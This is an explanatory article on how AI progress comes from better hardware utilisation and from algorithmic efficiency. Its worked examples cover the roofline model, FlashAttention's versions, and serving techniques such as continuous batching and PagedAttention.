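# Utilisation gains and algorithmic gains as sources of AI progress without new hardware

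## What utilisation gains and algorithmic gains are

AI systems run on accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs and TPUs, built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Developers can get more work done by buying more or newer accelerators, but they can also get more out of the ones they have already installed. A utilisation gain comes from better software that keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy for more of the time, so that the same accelerator does more useful operations per second while the model and its result stay essentially unchanged. An algorithmic gain comes from a better method that reaches a given level of performance with fewer operations. Both are measured using the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of these it does per second, written FLOP/s.

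A utilisation gain can be enormous if the original program uses the hardware poorly enough. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, studied where faster computing would come from once transistors stopped shrinking. To demonstrate one source, they took a four-line matrix multiplication in Python, which is easy to write but slow to run, and rewrote it in stages to suit the processor. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, moving from Python to C made the program 47 times faster, and the final version ran 62,806 times faster than the first. FastCode's teaching slides (2024) go through the same exercise in smaller steps. "Peak" here means the FLOP/s that the processor would reach if its arithmetic units never had to wait.

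| Version | Time (seconds) | Speed-up over the row above | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | about 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| Loops spread over the processor's cores | 3.04 | 18 | 5.4% |
| Matrices split recursively into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 | 12.6% |
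| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 41.7% |

Every version uses the same method, schoolbook multiplication, whose work grows with the cube of the matrix size. Each therefore does about 137 billion operations to multiply two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which matches the last version's 352 billion operations per second for 0.39 seconds. After a speed-up of more than 50,000 times, the processor still reaches only about 40% of its peak.

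The factor of 60,000 depends heavily on the baseline, though. Intel's Math Kernel Library, which professionals had already tuned, took 0.41 seconds on the same task, so all this work gains only about 5% over it. AI developers mostly start from libraries like this, so most of them can't expect a gain anywhere near 60,000. The factors of about two in the later rows of the table are a better guide. Leiserson and colleagues expected gains from software and algorithms to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

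### The identity that keeps the gains apart

In *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, tailoring software to the hardware and finding new algorithms appear as separate sources of speed. One line of arithmetic shows how they combine:

**time = F / (N × P × U)**

F is the number of operations the task needs, N is the number of chips, P is the peak FLOP/s of each chip, and U is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak used for needed operations. For the last row of the table, F is 137 billion, N is 1, P is about 836 billion and U is about 0.42, which reproduces the 0.39 seconds.

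A utilisation gain raises U, as in every row of the table. An algorithmic gain lowers F. For example, Strassen's algorithm for matrix multiplication cuts the operations by an eighth when applied once and by about 23% when applied twice, but it needs extra working memory.

For a more realistic example, suppose a developer trains a language model with 100 billion parameters on 1.67 trillion tokens (the word fragments such models read and write). A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so F is about 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer has 1,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, roughly the figure that *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses for Nvidia's H100. At a utilisation of 30%, the run takes 38.6 days.

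If engineers raise utilisation from 30% to 45%, the run takes 25.7 days, a gain of 1.5. If researchers instead find a training method that needs half the operations, and utilisation stays at 30%, the run takes 19.3 days, a gain of 2. With both changes, it takes 12.9 days, a gain of 1.5 × 2 = 3.

It is safer to report such gains as factors than as days, because the days saved depend on the order of the gains. The utilisation gain is a factor of 1.5 in either order, but it saves 12.9 days if it comes before the algorithmic gain and only 6.4 days if it comes after, because the run is already shorter by then.

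The standard measure of U for neural networks is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the number of operations the model needs per second divided by the chips' combined peak FLOP/s at a stated precision. Engineers calculate the numerator from the model's design and the length of the run. In the example, the model needs 10²⁴ operations over 38.6 days, or 3 × 10¹⁷ per second. The chips' combined peak is 10¹⁸ per second, so the MFU is 30%.

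That definition counts only the operations the model needs. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recompute them later. Recomputation keeps the chip busy, but MFU excludes it because the model did not need the extra operations. If MFU included them, a program could improve its score by doing redundant work.

### Why chips fall short of their peak

Much of the gap between U and 1 comes from memory. A chip can't multiply two numbers before they arrive, and memory delivers them at a limited rate. The roofline model is a simple way to see which limit applies. It needs one property of the program, its arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations done per byte moved to or from memory. With B for the number of bytes the memory can move per second, and I for the intensity, the highest speed the chip can reach is

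**attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of P and B × I**

On a graph of speed against intensity, this is a slope that runs up into a flat line, which is where the name comes from. The two lines meet at an intensity of P / B, the chip's balance point. If the memory of the chip in the training example moves 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, its balance point is about 330 FLOP per byte. Tasks above that intensity are limited by arithmetic speed, while those below it are memory-bound, meaning they are limited by how fast data moves.

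Multiplying two large square matrices has an intensity well above the balance point. If each matrix has n rows and columns, the multiplication takes 2n³ operations. If each number takes up two bytes, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, so the intensity is n/3 FLOP per byte. For n = 4,096, that is about 1,365.

By contrast, multiplying one matrix by a single column of numbers takes 2n² operations and moves about 2n² bytes, nearly all of them for the matrix, so the intensity is about 1. The chip can then reach at most 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s however fast its arithmetic units are, which is 0.3% of its peak. Generating one answer for one user with a language model is similar, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for every new token. The usual remedy is batching, which means processing several requests together so that one read of the weights serves them all.

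Intensity also depends on how well the program is written. The figure of n/3 assumes that each number crosses between memory and chip only once. A poorly written program that fetches both numbers again for every multiplication and addition does two operations per four bytes, or 0.5 FLOP per byte, and its ceiling falls to 0.15% of peak. Changing the order of the loops and working in blocks helped so much in the matrix example because both changes let the processor reuse numbers it had already fetched. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) show two multiplications with the same abstract algorithm and operation count that differ in speed by a factor of ten. The lecturer rates memory efficiency as about ten times more important than the number of arithmetic operations.

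The factors in the identity always multiply, but changing one can change another. In a memory-bound task, a method that halves the operations but moves the same number of bytes saves no time, because U halves along with F. Strassen's algorithm has a milder version of this risk. If its extra memory use pushed utilisation in the matrix example from 42% to below 37%, that would cancel the saving of one eighth.

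A method can also increase the number of operations and still save time. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The chips do more operations in total, but the answer can arrive sooner because they read the large model's weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. Researchers therefore have to measure running time to tell whether a claimed algorithmic gain is a speed-up, and count operations to tell which kind of gain produced a claimed speed-up.

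The roofline is also only an upper limit. Chips lose further time waiting for results from other chips or sitting idle between steps, and both are common in runs on thousands of accelerators.

### What a change of number format does

The definition of MFU includes "at a stated precision" because a chip's peak depends on precision, the number of bits used for each number. Many accelerators do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. Suppose a chip peaks at 1,000 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers and at 2,000 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. A program that runs at 400 TFLOP/s has a utilisation of 40% against the 16-bit peak. Its developers then switch to 8-bit numbers, and it runs at 600 TFLOP/s.

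The program is 1.5 times faster, but its utilisation against the new peak has dropped to 30%, so the software would look worse on MFU alone. Utilisation against the old peak would rise to 60%, but a very good 8-bit program could then score above 100%, which makes no sense as a utilisation. The cleanest way to report the change is as a separate factor. The usable peak P doubled and U fell to three quarters of its previous value, giving a speedup of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5.

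Another reason to keep format changes separate is that they can alter the result, and a single change can affect F, P and U at once. Shorter numbers round more coarsely, and if the model then needs more training to reach the same performance, F rises and offsets some of the gain. Shorter numbers also take up fewer bytes, so a memory-bound program may speed up even on a chip that does 8-bit arithmetic no faster than 16-bit.

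New chips make the accounting harder. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) imagines a company that buys a chip with fast low-precision arithmetic. Its engineers work hard to make the model tolerate the lower precision, and the price falls by a factor of 1.3. Byrnes would count that gain as hardware progress, since the new chip offers more peak FLOP/s per dollar, and he warns that also counting it as algorithmic progress would count it twice. That seems right when the format change comes with a new chip. But if the company changes formats on a chip it already owns, there is no hardware purchase to credit, so the gain needs to be counted separately.

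### Which gains people call "algorithmic"

Writers on AI progress disagree on how much of this the word "algorithmic" covers. The narrow usage counts only F. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) follows this usage. It multiplies the FLOP per training image by the number of images in each pass through the data and by the number of passes a network needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. This product fell 44-fold by 2019. Software that does the same operations in half the time changes none of the three numbers, so the measure excludes utilisation gains.

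Hernandez and Brown counted operations because they had typically found their research limited more by arithmetic than by memory or communication. The operation count is a reasonable proxy for running time in such cases, but a poor one for memory-bound tasks.

They also kept dollar cost apart from their measure. In its summary of the work, OpenAI explains that the cost of a training run also reflects the underlying hardware, how well the software uses it, and the cloud infrastructure. For a second, harder image-recognition target, Hernandez and Brown found a 10-fold fall in operations. On the same target, entrants in DawnBench, a public contest, cut the cost of training from $2,323 to $12.60, or 184-fold. The operation count therefore misses much of the fall in cost, but the two comparisons have different starting points, so dividing one by the other would give only a rough idea of what hardware,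 cloud prices and utilisation contributed together.

Elsewhere, the paper separates the two kinds of gain less clearly. As a precedent for algorithmic progress, Hernandez and Brown cite a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems on which commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years on fixed hardware. But the benchmark measures search time, which depends on both F and U, so more efficient code for an unchanged method would also have shortened it.

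Barnett uses the word much more broadly. He catalogued 36 "algorithmic innovations" behind two openly released language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and explicitly included improvements in hardware utilisation. His list includes the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but also FlashAttention and ZeRO, which don't change what the model computes. FlashAttention speeds up one part of a Transformer by moving less data, and ZeRO saves memory by splitting data structures used in training across chips, instead of keeping a full copy on each.

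Barnett recorded the distinction in the appendix of *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, where 13 of the 36 entries, including FlashAttention and ZeRO, are marked as more efficient ways of performing mathematically equivalent operations. The three entries on 8-bit number formats are not marked, which fits the case for treating precision separately. Mathematical equivalence is a good practical test for a utilisation gain. It also means that researchers can check such a gain by running a few steps on enough chips, without training a whole model, because the result is bound to be identical. Eight of the 13 marked innovations needed only a negligible number of operations to develop, compared with one of the other 23.

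The broad usage causes confusion when it is combined with a figure based on the narrow one. Barnett opens with an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If compute means operations, FlashAttention and ZeRO contribute nothing to that fall, although they are on his list of algorithmic innovations. Byrnes avoids the problem by using a separate term, "optimizations", for work that would not show up in a FLOP metric but matters just as much for cost. His category is wider than utilisation because it also includes changes of precision. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, instead uses a single term, "compute multipliers", for anything that cuts the compute or money needed for a given performance, including better use of the hardware.

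The choice of definition matters in practice for Barnett's question. He studied two kinds of limit that governments might place on AI developers: a cap on the total operations a developer may use, and a cap on the hardware it may own. Both kinds of gain let a developer train a better model in the same time under a hardware cap, but only an algorithmic gain does so under an operations cap, because higher utilisation just uses up the allowance sooner.

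## How FlashAttention sped up attention without changing its result

Attention is the part of a Transformer that combines information from different tokens. For every token, the model computes three short lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares each query with every key, which gives one score per pair of tokens. A function called softmax then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values. Models run many copies of this process, called heads, in parallel.

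With N tokens and d numbers in each query, key and value, one head computes (leaving out a constant scaling factor)

**S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV**

Q, K and V are tables with N rows and d columns, but S and P have N rows and N columns, so their size grows with the square of the text length. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, N is 1,024 and d is 64, so Q holds about 65,000 numbers and S holds more than a million.

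### Why standard attention is memory-bound

The standard implementation computes each of the three formulas with a separate kernel, a small program for one step of the computation. The kernels pass results through the chip's main memory. The first writes S there, the second reads S and writes P, and the third reads P.

On Nvidia's A100, main memory delivers 1.5 to 2.0 TB per second. On-chip memory is much faster, at around 19 TB per second, but each of the chip's 108 processing units has only 192 KB of it. In GPT-2, the score matrix S for a single attention head takes up about 2 MB, so it doesn't fit in one unit's on-chip memory.

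By the roofline model, every step of standard attention is memory-bound on an A100. The chip peaks at 312 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so its balance point is between 156 and 208 FLOP per byte. Computing S takes 2N²d operations and writes 2N² bytes, so its intensity is at most d, or 64 FLOP per byte. Softmax does only a few operations on each number it reads and writes, so its intensity is close to 1.

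### Tiling, a running softmax and recomputation

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this traffic through kernel fusion, doing all three steps in one kernel that never writes S or P to main memory. Softmax made this difficult because it divides by a sum over the whole row, so it seems to need every score in the row before it can produce a single weight.

Their answer combined two established techniques. With tiling, the kernel cuts Q, K and V into blocks small enough for on-chip memory. It loads a block of keys and values, computes their scores against a block of queries, adds the outcome to a partial result and throws the scores away. To make the partial results add up correctly, it keeps three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of values (o). When a new block arrives with scores sⱼ and values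 vⱼ, the update is

**m′ = max(m, largest sⱼ)**

**ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′)**

**o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ**

After the last block, the output is o / ℓ. Subtracting the largest score stops the exponentials from overflowing, and the factor e^(m − m′) rescales the old sums whenever a larger score turns up. (The first version of FlashAttention divided by ℓ after every block. Version 2 left the division to the end, as here.)

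For example, suppose the first block has scores 1 and 2 with values 10 and 20. Then the maximum score is m = 2, the sum of exponentials is ℓ = e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.368, and the weighted sum of values is o = 10e⁻¹ + 20 = 23.68. The second block has one score of 4 with value 30, which raises m to 4. The kernel therefore multiplies the old sums by e⁻² and adds the new terms, which gives ℓ = 1.185 and o = 33.20. The output is o/ℓ = 28.02, the same as with an ordinary softmax over all three scores.

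The other technique, recomputation, is for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters during training. This pass needs P again, so standard attention keeps it in memory. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the softmax statistics for each row, and recalculates S and P block by block on the chip. Recomputation normally saves memory but takes more time. In FlashAttention it also saves time, because recalculating P is faster than fetching it from memory.

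FlashAttention gives the same result as standard attention, up to rounding. In *FlashAttention-3*, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) compared 16-bit implementations of both with a 64-bit reference, on inputs that included a few extreme values. FlashAttention, which holds its intermediate results in 32 bits, had a typical error of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for standard attention.

### More operations in less time

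Dao and colleagues timed a combined forward and backward pass of both versions on an A100, using the attention of a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1,024 tokens.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (GFLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 | 13% more |
| Data moved to and from main memory (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 | 9.2 times less |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 times faster |

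The absolute operation counts look too low for the stated batch of 64 texts (the usual formula gives about 825 GFLOP for standard attention), so the ratio between them is safer to use. A measure that counts all operations performed would show a 13% loss, but the extra operations are recomputation, so a measure that counts only the operations the model needs would show no change.

Memory traffic accounts for much of the difference in running time. At the A100's bandwidth, moving 40.3 GB takes 20 to 27 milliseconds, which is half to two thirds of the standard version's time. Moving 4.4 GB takes 2 to 3 of FlashAttention's 7.3 milliseconds, so most of its time goes to other work. Dao and colleagues saw this when they varied the block size. Larger blocks reduced both the traffic and the running time, but the time stopped falling beyond a size of 256. They also proved that no exact method can improve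 on the growth rate of FlashAttention's memory traffic for every size of on-chip memory. Later versions had to get most of their gains from something other than reducing memory traffic.

Before FlashAttention, many researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it, which reduces the number of operations. Dao and colleagues point out that many of these methods saved little or no running time. On a benchmark with texts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the six approximate methods they tested trained 1.3 to 2.5 times faster than a standard Transformer, while FlashAttention trained 2.4 times faster. The fastest of the six, Linformer, averaged 54.9 points, compared with 59.3 for the standard Transformer. Approximate methods do become faster than FlashAttention on long enough texts, because their number of operations can grow in proportion to the text length instead of its square. In timings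 of attention alone, some matched FlashAttention's speed at between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

### From a faster kernel to a faster training run

Attention is only one part of a training step, so a faster attention kernel speeds up the whole run by less. Amdahl's law gives the relation. If a part takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, then

**overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)**

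If attention takes 30% of the step's time and becomes 3 times faster, the whole step becomes 1 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 1.25 times faster. Even if attention took no time, the step would be only 1.43 times faster.

Dao and colleagues compared their code with Hugging Face's widely used implementation and the better-optimised Megatron-LM in full GPT-2 runs on eight A100s.

| Model | Hugging Face | Megatron-LM | With FlashAttention |
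|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9.5 days | 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 medium | 21.0 days | 11.5 days | 6.9 days |

The models predicted text equally well to within rounding. Training with FlashAttention was 3.5 and 3.0 times faster than with Hugging Face, but only 1.7 times faster than with Megatron-LM. Byrnes writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that FlashAttention alone apparently made some training setups 3 times faster, and he seems to be using the Hugging Face comparison. Megatron-LM was already about 2 times faster than Hugging Face for other reasons, so 1.7 is the fairer estimate of what FlashAttention added.

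The gain was smaller still for BERT-large, an earlier language model. Nvidia's code, which had set a speed record in the public MLPerf contest, took 20.0 minutes to reach the target accuracy, while FlashAttention took 17.4, a gain of 15%. These are averages over ten runs with a spread of about 1.5 minutes either way, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The texts were only 512 tokens long, so S was a quarter of its size in GPT-2.

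A faster attention kernel speeds up training much more when texts are long. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) describes a second version of the kernel that was around twice as fast as the first. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised training speed by 4% with texts of about 2,000 tokens and by 29% with texts of about 8,000. If the kernel was exactly twice as fast in both cases, Amdahl's law implies that attention had been taking about 7% of training time at the shorter length and 45% at the longer one.

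### Versions 2, 3 and 4

Each later version came from a new bottleneck, and versions 3 and 4 also came from a new chip.

| Version | Chip | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Best speed (TFLOP/s) | Utilisation | Previous version on the same chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (2023) | A100 | 312 | 230 | 50–73% | 25–40% |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | 989 | 740 | up to 75% | 35% |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | 2,250 | 1,613 | up to 71% | does not run |

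These figures cover only attention, mostly in favourable cases. The backward-pass figures also count recomputed operations as useful work, whereas MFU excludes them.

Version 2 ran on the same chip as version 1, so its gain came entirely from better utilisation. Ordinary matrix multiplication reached 80–90% of the A100's peak, and Dao traced attention's lower utilisation to how the kernel divided its work. Long texts usually come in small batches, which left some of the 108 processing units idle, so he also split the work along the length of the text. Within each unit, he gave groups of threads different queries instead of different keys, so they no longer had to exchange partial results. He also removed some of the rescaling in the softmax, because the A100 does such operations 16 times more slowly than matrix multiplication.

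The H100's peak (P) is 3.2 times the A100's, but version 2 reached only 35% of it. That was half its utilisation (U) on the A100, so attention ran only about 1.5 times faster on the new chip. This was partly because version 2 didn't use the H100's new instructions, and partly because the exponentials in the softmax run on a separate, much slower unit. At d = 128, attention does 512 matrix-multiplication operations for every exponential, but the H100 computes exponentials 256 times more slowly than it does those operations. The exponentials therefore take half as long as the multiplications, and if the chip did one after the other, utilisation could not exceed about 67%. Shah and colleagues overlapped the two by having one group of threads compute its softmax while another multiplies. In one test, removing this overlap lowered the speed from 661 to 582 TFLOP/s.

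An 8-bit version reached nearly 1,200 TFLOP/s. Its typical error was 9.1 × 10⁻³, almost 50 times that of the 16-bit version, so the extra speed should be classed as a gain from lower precision.

On the B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the imbalance got worse. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) note in *FlashAttention-4* that matrix multiplication is more than twice as fast as on the H100, but each processing unit still computes 16 exponentials per clock cycle. For a typical block, the exponentials and the multiplications now each take 1,024 cycles. Version 4 therefore calculates 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's general arithmetic units. It also skips the rescaling by e^(m − m′) unless the largest score has risen a lot, which is safe because o and ℓ stay on the same scale until the final division. In the backward pass, the bottleneck is on-chip memory,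 so pairs of thread groups share data and each loads less.

FlashAttention-3 could not run on the B200, because that chip doesn't support the H100's matrix instructions. From version 2 on the A100 to version 4 on the B200, the best speed for attention rose 7.0-fold and the chips' peak speed rose 7.2-fold. Versions 3 and 4 were substantial gains for anyone who already owned the chip each was written for, but across chip generations they only kept utilisation about where version 2 had left it. Byrnes illustrates this by quoting the Red Queen from *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. A forecaster who multiplied the growth in peak FLOP/s by the speed-up from each new kernel would count much of the progress twice.

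Some of the gain carries over between chips. Every version uses tiling and the running softmax, so each keeps the original saving in memory traffic. Version 4 also starts the longest jobs first, which helps on older chips too. Zadouri and colleagues measured gains of 4–14% from this ordering on an H200, which is from the same generation as the H100. But developers still have to adapt the kernel to new chips, sometimes even within a generation. According to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels for consumer Blackwell chips can't make full use of the data-centre ones, because the two kinds of chip move data to their arithmetic units differently.

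Once a kernel fits its chip well, the remaining gains look small. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that improved on version 4 by 7.3% on average across 24 cases on the B200, but was 1.5% slower in the forward pass when each token attends only to earlier ones, as in most language models. Version 4 was originally up to 1.3 times faster than cuDNN, Nvidia's own library, but newer releases of cuDNN have adopted many of version 4's techniques and are now about as fast.

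FlashAttention may soon be rewritten again. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so there is less reason to use the polynomial. According to *Attn-QAT* (2026), Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is expected to speed up matrix multiplication again but compute exponentials at the same rate as the B300, unless programmers switch them to 16-bit numbers.

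### Longer texts at an affordable price

FlashAttention also saves memory. Because it never stores S or P in full, the extra memory it needs grows in proportion to the text length instead of its square. Dao and colleagues measured savings of up to 20-fold over other exact methods. Developers can use the saved memory and time to train models on longer texts than they could before.

With FlashAttention, GPT-2 small trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens in 3.6 days, compared with 4.7 days for Megatron-LM on texts of about 1,000 tokens. The longer context also improved its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18.2 to 17.5. This improvement isn't a utilisation gain, since the model has changed, but the utilisation gain freed the training time for the longer context. Reporting only the training time would give a speedup of 1.3 times and leave out the better model.

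Longer inputs also improved results on other tasks, though not steadily. On a set of European Court of Human Rights cases, classification scores rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384.

The most extreme case was Path-X, a test in which a model reads a picture one pixel at a time, about 16,000 in all, and decides whether a line connects two points. Earlier Transformers had either run out of memory or done no better than guessing, so there was no successful run to compare speeds with. A Transformer with FlashAttention got 61.4% right. Exact attention still could not handle a harder version with 64,000 pixels. Dao and colleagues got 63.1% on that version with a variant that skips most blocks of S, which is faster still but only approximates attention.

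## How batching and memory management raised serving throughput

FlashAttention speeds up one step of the computation. A serving engine, the software that runs a trained model for many users, can also raise utilisation by choosing which requests to process together and how to store their data.

A model answers a prompt in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. Every new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the engine stores their keys and values in a KV cache instead of recalculating them at each step.

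### Why decoding leaves a chip almost idle

A model with 13 billion parameters at 16 bits each has 26 GB of weights. An H100 can read 3.35 TB per second from memory, and its 16-bit peak is 989 TFLOP/s. With a single user, the chip has to read all 26 GB for every new token, which takes 7.8 milliseconds and limits output to about 129 tokens per second. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, or 26 billion in all, which the chip could finish in 0.03 milliseconds at its peak rate. It spends the rest of the time waiting for data, so it reaches about 0.3% of its peak.

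With a batch of 64 requests, and ignoring the KV cache for now, one read of the weights produces 64 tokens. The arithmetic takes 1.7 milliseconds, still much less than the read, so each user gets the same 129 tokens per second as before. The total rises to about 8,250 tokens per second, or 22% of peak. On this simple model, extra requests add no time until the batch reaches about 295, the chip's balance point. The real crossover can come later. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve*, expected the crossover at about 200 tokens on an A100, but measured it at 500–600 when they split the model across several chips, because of fixed overheads.

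Batching raises throughput much less in prefill than in decode, because prefill already processes hundreds or thousands of tokens each time the GPU reads the weights. When Agrawal and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on one A100, a single prompt of 1,024 tokens brought prefill throughput close to its maximum, while decode throughput grew roughly in line with the batch size.

### How memory limits the batch

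The KV cache makes large batches hard to reach. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, worked out its size for OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Each token needs a key and a value in each of 40 layers. Each of these has 5,120 numbers of two bytes, so the total is

**2 × 40 × 5,120 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.8 MB per token**

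A request of 2,048 tokens, the longest OPT can handle, takes up about 1.6 GB. The weights leave 54 GB free on an 80 GB chip, enough for about 33 such requests, so the batch of 64 would not fit. Kwon and colleagues used a 40 GB A100, which had only 12 GB left for the cache, enough for seven full-length requests.

The chip also takes time to read the cache. All requests in a batch share the weights, but each has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce the cache-reading time per request. In the H100 example, every full-length request adds about 0.5 milliseconds to each step. With 33 of them, the chip spends about 16 milliseconds per step reading caches, twice as long as it spends reading the weights.

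Many newer models have smaller caches because their designers changed the attention mechanism, but users' texts have also grown longer. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) reports tests in which a GPU server running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 at 16-bit precision could hold only 32 active sequences of 16,000 tokens each.

### Orca: scheduling at every token

Early serving engines formed a batch of requests and ran it until every request had finished. Suppose four requests need answers of 10, 20, 30 and 100 tokens. The batch runs for 100 steps and has 400 token slots, but only 160 produce useful tokens. New requests have to wait until the longest answer is finished.

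Orca, a serving system that Yu and colleagues presented in 2022, schedules requests at every token step instead. After each step, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones can take their places. In the example, a fifth request could start after step 10 instead of after step 100. Most widely used engines have adopted this method, which is now usually called continuous batching. It is a utilisation gain because each answer requires the same operations as before, but fewer slots sit empty.

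With continuous batching, the engine could usefully run more requests at once, which makes memory more of a bottleneck. Tests of Orca's successor provide the best available evidence of how much Orca's scheduling adds by itself.

### vLLM: storing the cache in blocks

Serving engines before 2023 stored each request's key-value cache in one continuous stretch of memory. Because the length of an answer wasn't known in advance, they typically reserved enough space for the longest possible one. A request that ended after 200 tokens still held space for 2,048. Reserved stretches of different sizes also left gaps between them that were too small for another request. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4–38.2% of the cache memory in these systems held actual keys and values.

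Their remedy, PagedAttention, is based on how operating systems manage memory. The engine divides the cache memory into equal blocks that each hold 16 tokens by default. A lookup table for each request lists which blocks hold its tokens and in what order, so the blocks can be anywhere in memory. When a request fills its last block, the engine gives it any free one, and when the request ends, other requests can use its blocks. A request can therefore waste at most 15 tokens' worth of space, or about 12 MB in the example. If the blocks run out, the engine pauses the newest requests and either moves their caches to the CPU's memory or recalculates them later.

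Looking up blocks takes extra time. The attention kernel in vLLM, the engine Kwon and colleagues built around PagedAttention, took 20–26% longer than the one in FasterTransformer, Nvidia's engine at the time. The larger batches more than made up for this slowdown. With request lengths drawn from real ChatGPT conversations, Kwon and colleagues measured how many requests per second each engine could take before its latency, the time users wait, rose sharply. Orca was not publicly available, so they wrote their own versions of it.

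| Compared with | Batching | Cache space reserved | vLLM's request rate at similar latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FasterTransformer | Whole requests | Longest possible answer | Up to 22 times higher |
| Orca (maximum) | Every token step | Longest possible answer | 2.7–8 times higher |
| Orca (oracle) | Every token step | True length, known in advance | 1.7–2.7 times higher |

Kwon and colleagues report that vLLM's throughput was 2–4 times that of earlier systems at the same latency. The oracle version could not exist in practice because it requires knowing the length of each answer in advance. Its throughput is still lower than vLLM's because it reserves memory for the whole answer from the first token. On OPT-13B, vLLM ran 2.2 times as many requests at once as the oracle version and 4.3 times as many as the maximum version, so most of the speed-up seems to come from larger batches.

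The table can also be used to estimate how much Orca's continuous batching raised throughput. FasterTransformer and the maximum version of Orca waste memory in much the same way, so the difference between them is mostly due to scheduling. If the factors of 22 and 8 come from the same test, continuous batching alone raised throughput nearly threefold. This estimate is rough because the comparison relies on a re-implementation of Orca and on a scheduler that Kwon and colleagues wrote for FasterTransformer.

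vLLM's lead over the better Orca versions shrank when memory wasn't the bottleneck. This happened with short requests to the 175-billion-parameter version of OPT on eight A100s. That setup left 264 GB for the key-value cache, so those Orca versions could also form large batches, and computation became the limit on throughput.

When many prompts start with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, vLLM can calculate the keys and values for that text once and let all the requests use them. This removes operations, so it lowers F in the identity and doesn't fit the definition of a utilisation gain. In a translation test, vLLM's throughput was 3.58 times that of the oracle version of Orca when every prompt began with the same five examples, and 1.67 times with one shared example. Some of that gain is from better memory use and some from skipped work, but the throughput figures alone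 don't show how much comes from each.

### Throughput against latency

A larger batch produces more tokens in total, but each user may get them more slowly. The H100 example shows the size of this slowdown, assuming every request has a full-length cache and the chip reads memory at full speed.

| Requests in the batch | Time per step (ms) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of peak |
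|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 121 | 121 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 11.6 | 86 | 691 | 1.9% |
| 16 | 15.4 | 65 | 1,039 | 2.9% |
| 33 | 23.5 | 43 | 1,403 | 3.9% |

Increasing the batch from one request to 33 makes each user's answer take 2.9 times as long but cuts the chip time per token 11.6-fold. The full batch reaches only 4% of peak, compared with 22% for a batch of 64 without caches.

This trade-off seems to show up in prices. Anthropic charged roughly 6–12 times the normal price for "Fast Mode", which ran its Claude models at 2.5 times the speed. According to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)*, a set of notes on the InferenceX v2 benchmark, smaller batches would produce this pattern without special hardware. This interpretation comes from outside Anthropic, but it fits the arithmetic above reasonably well.

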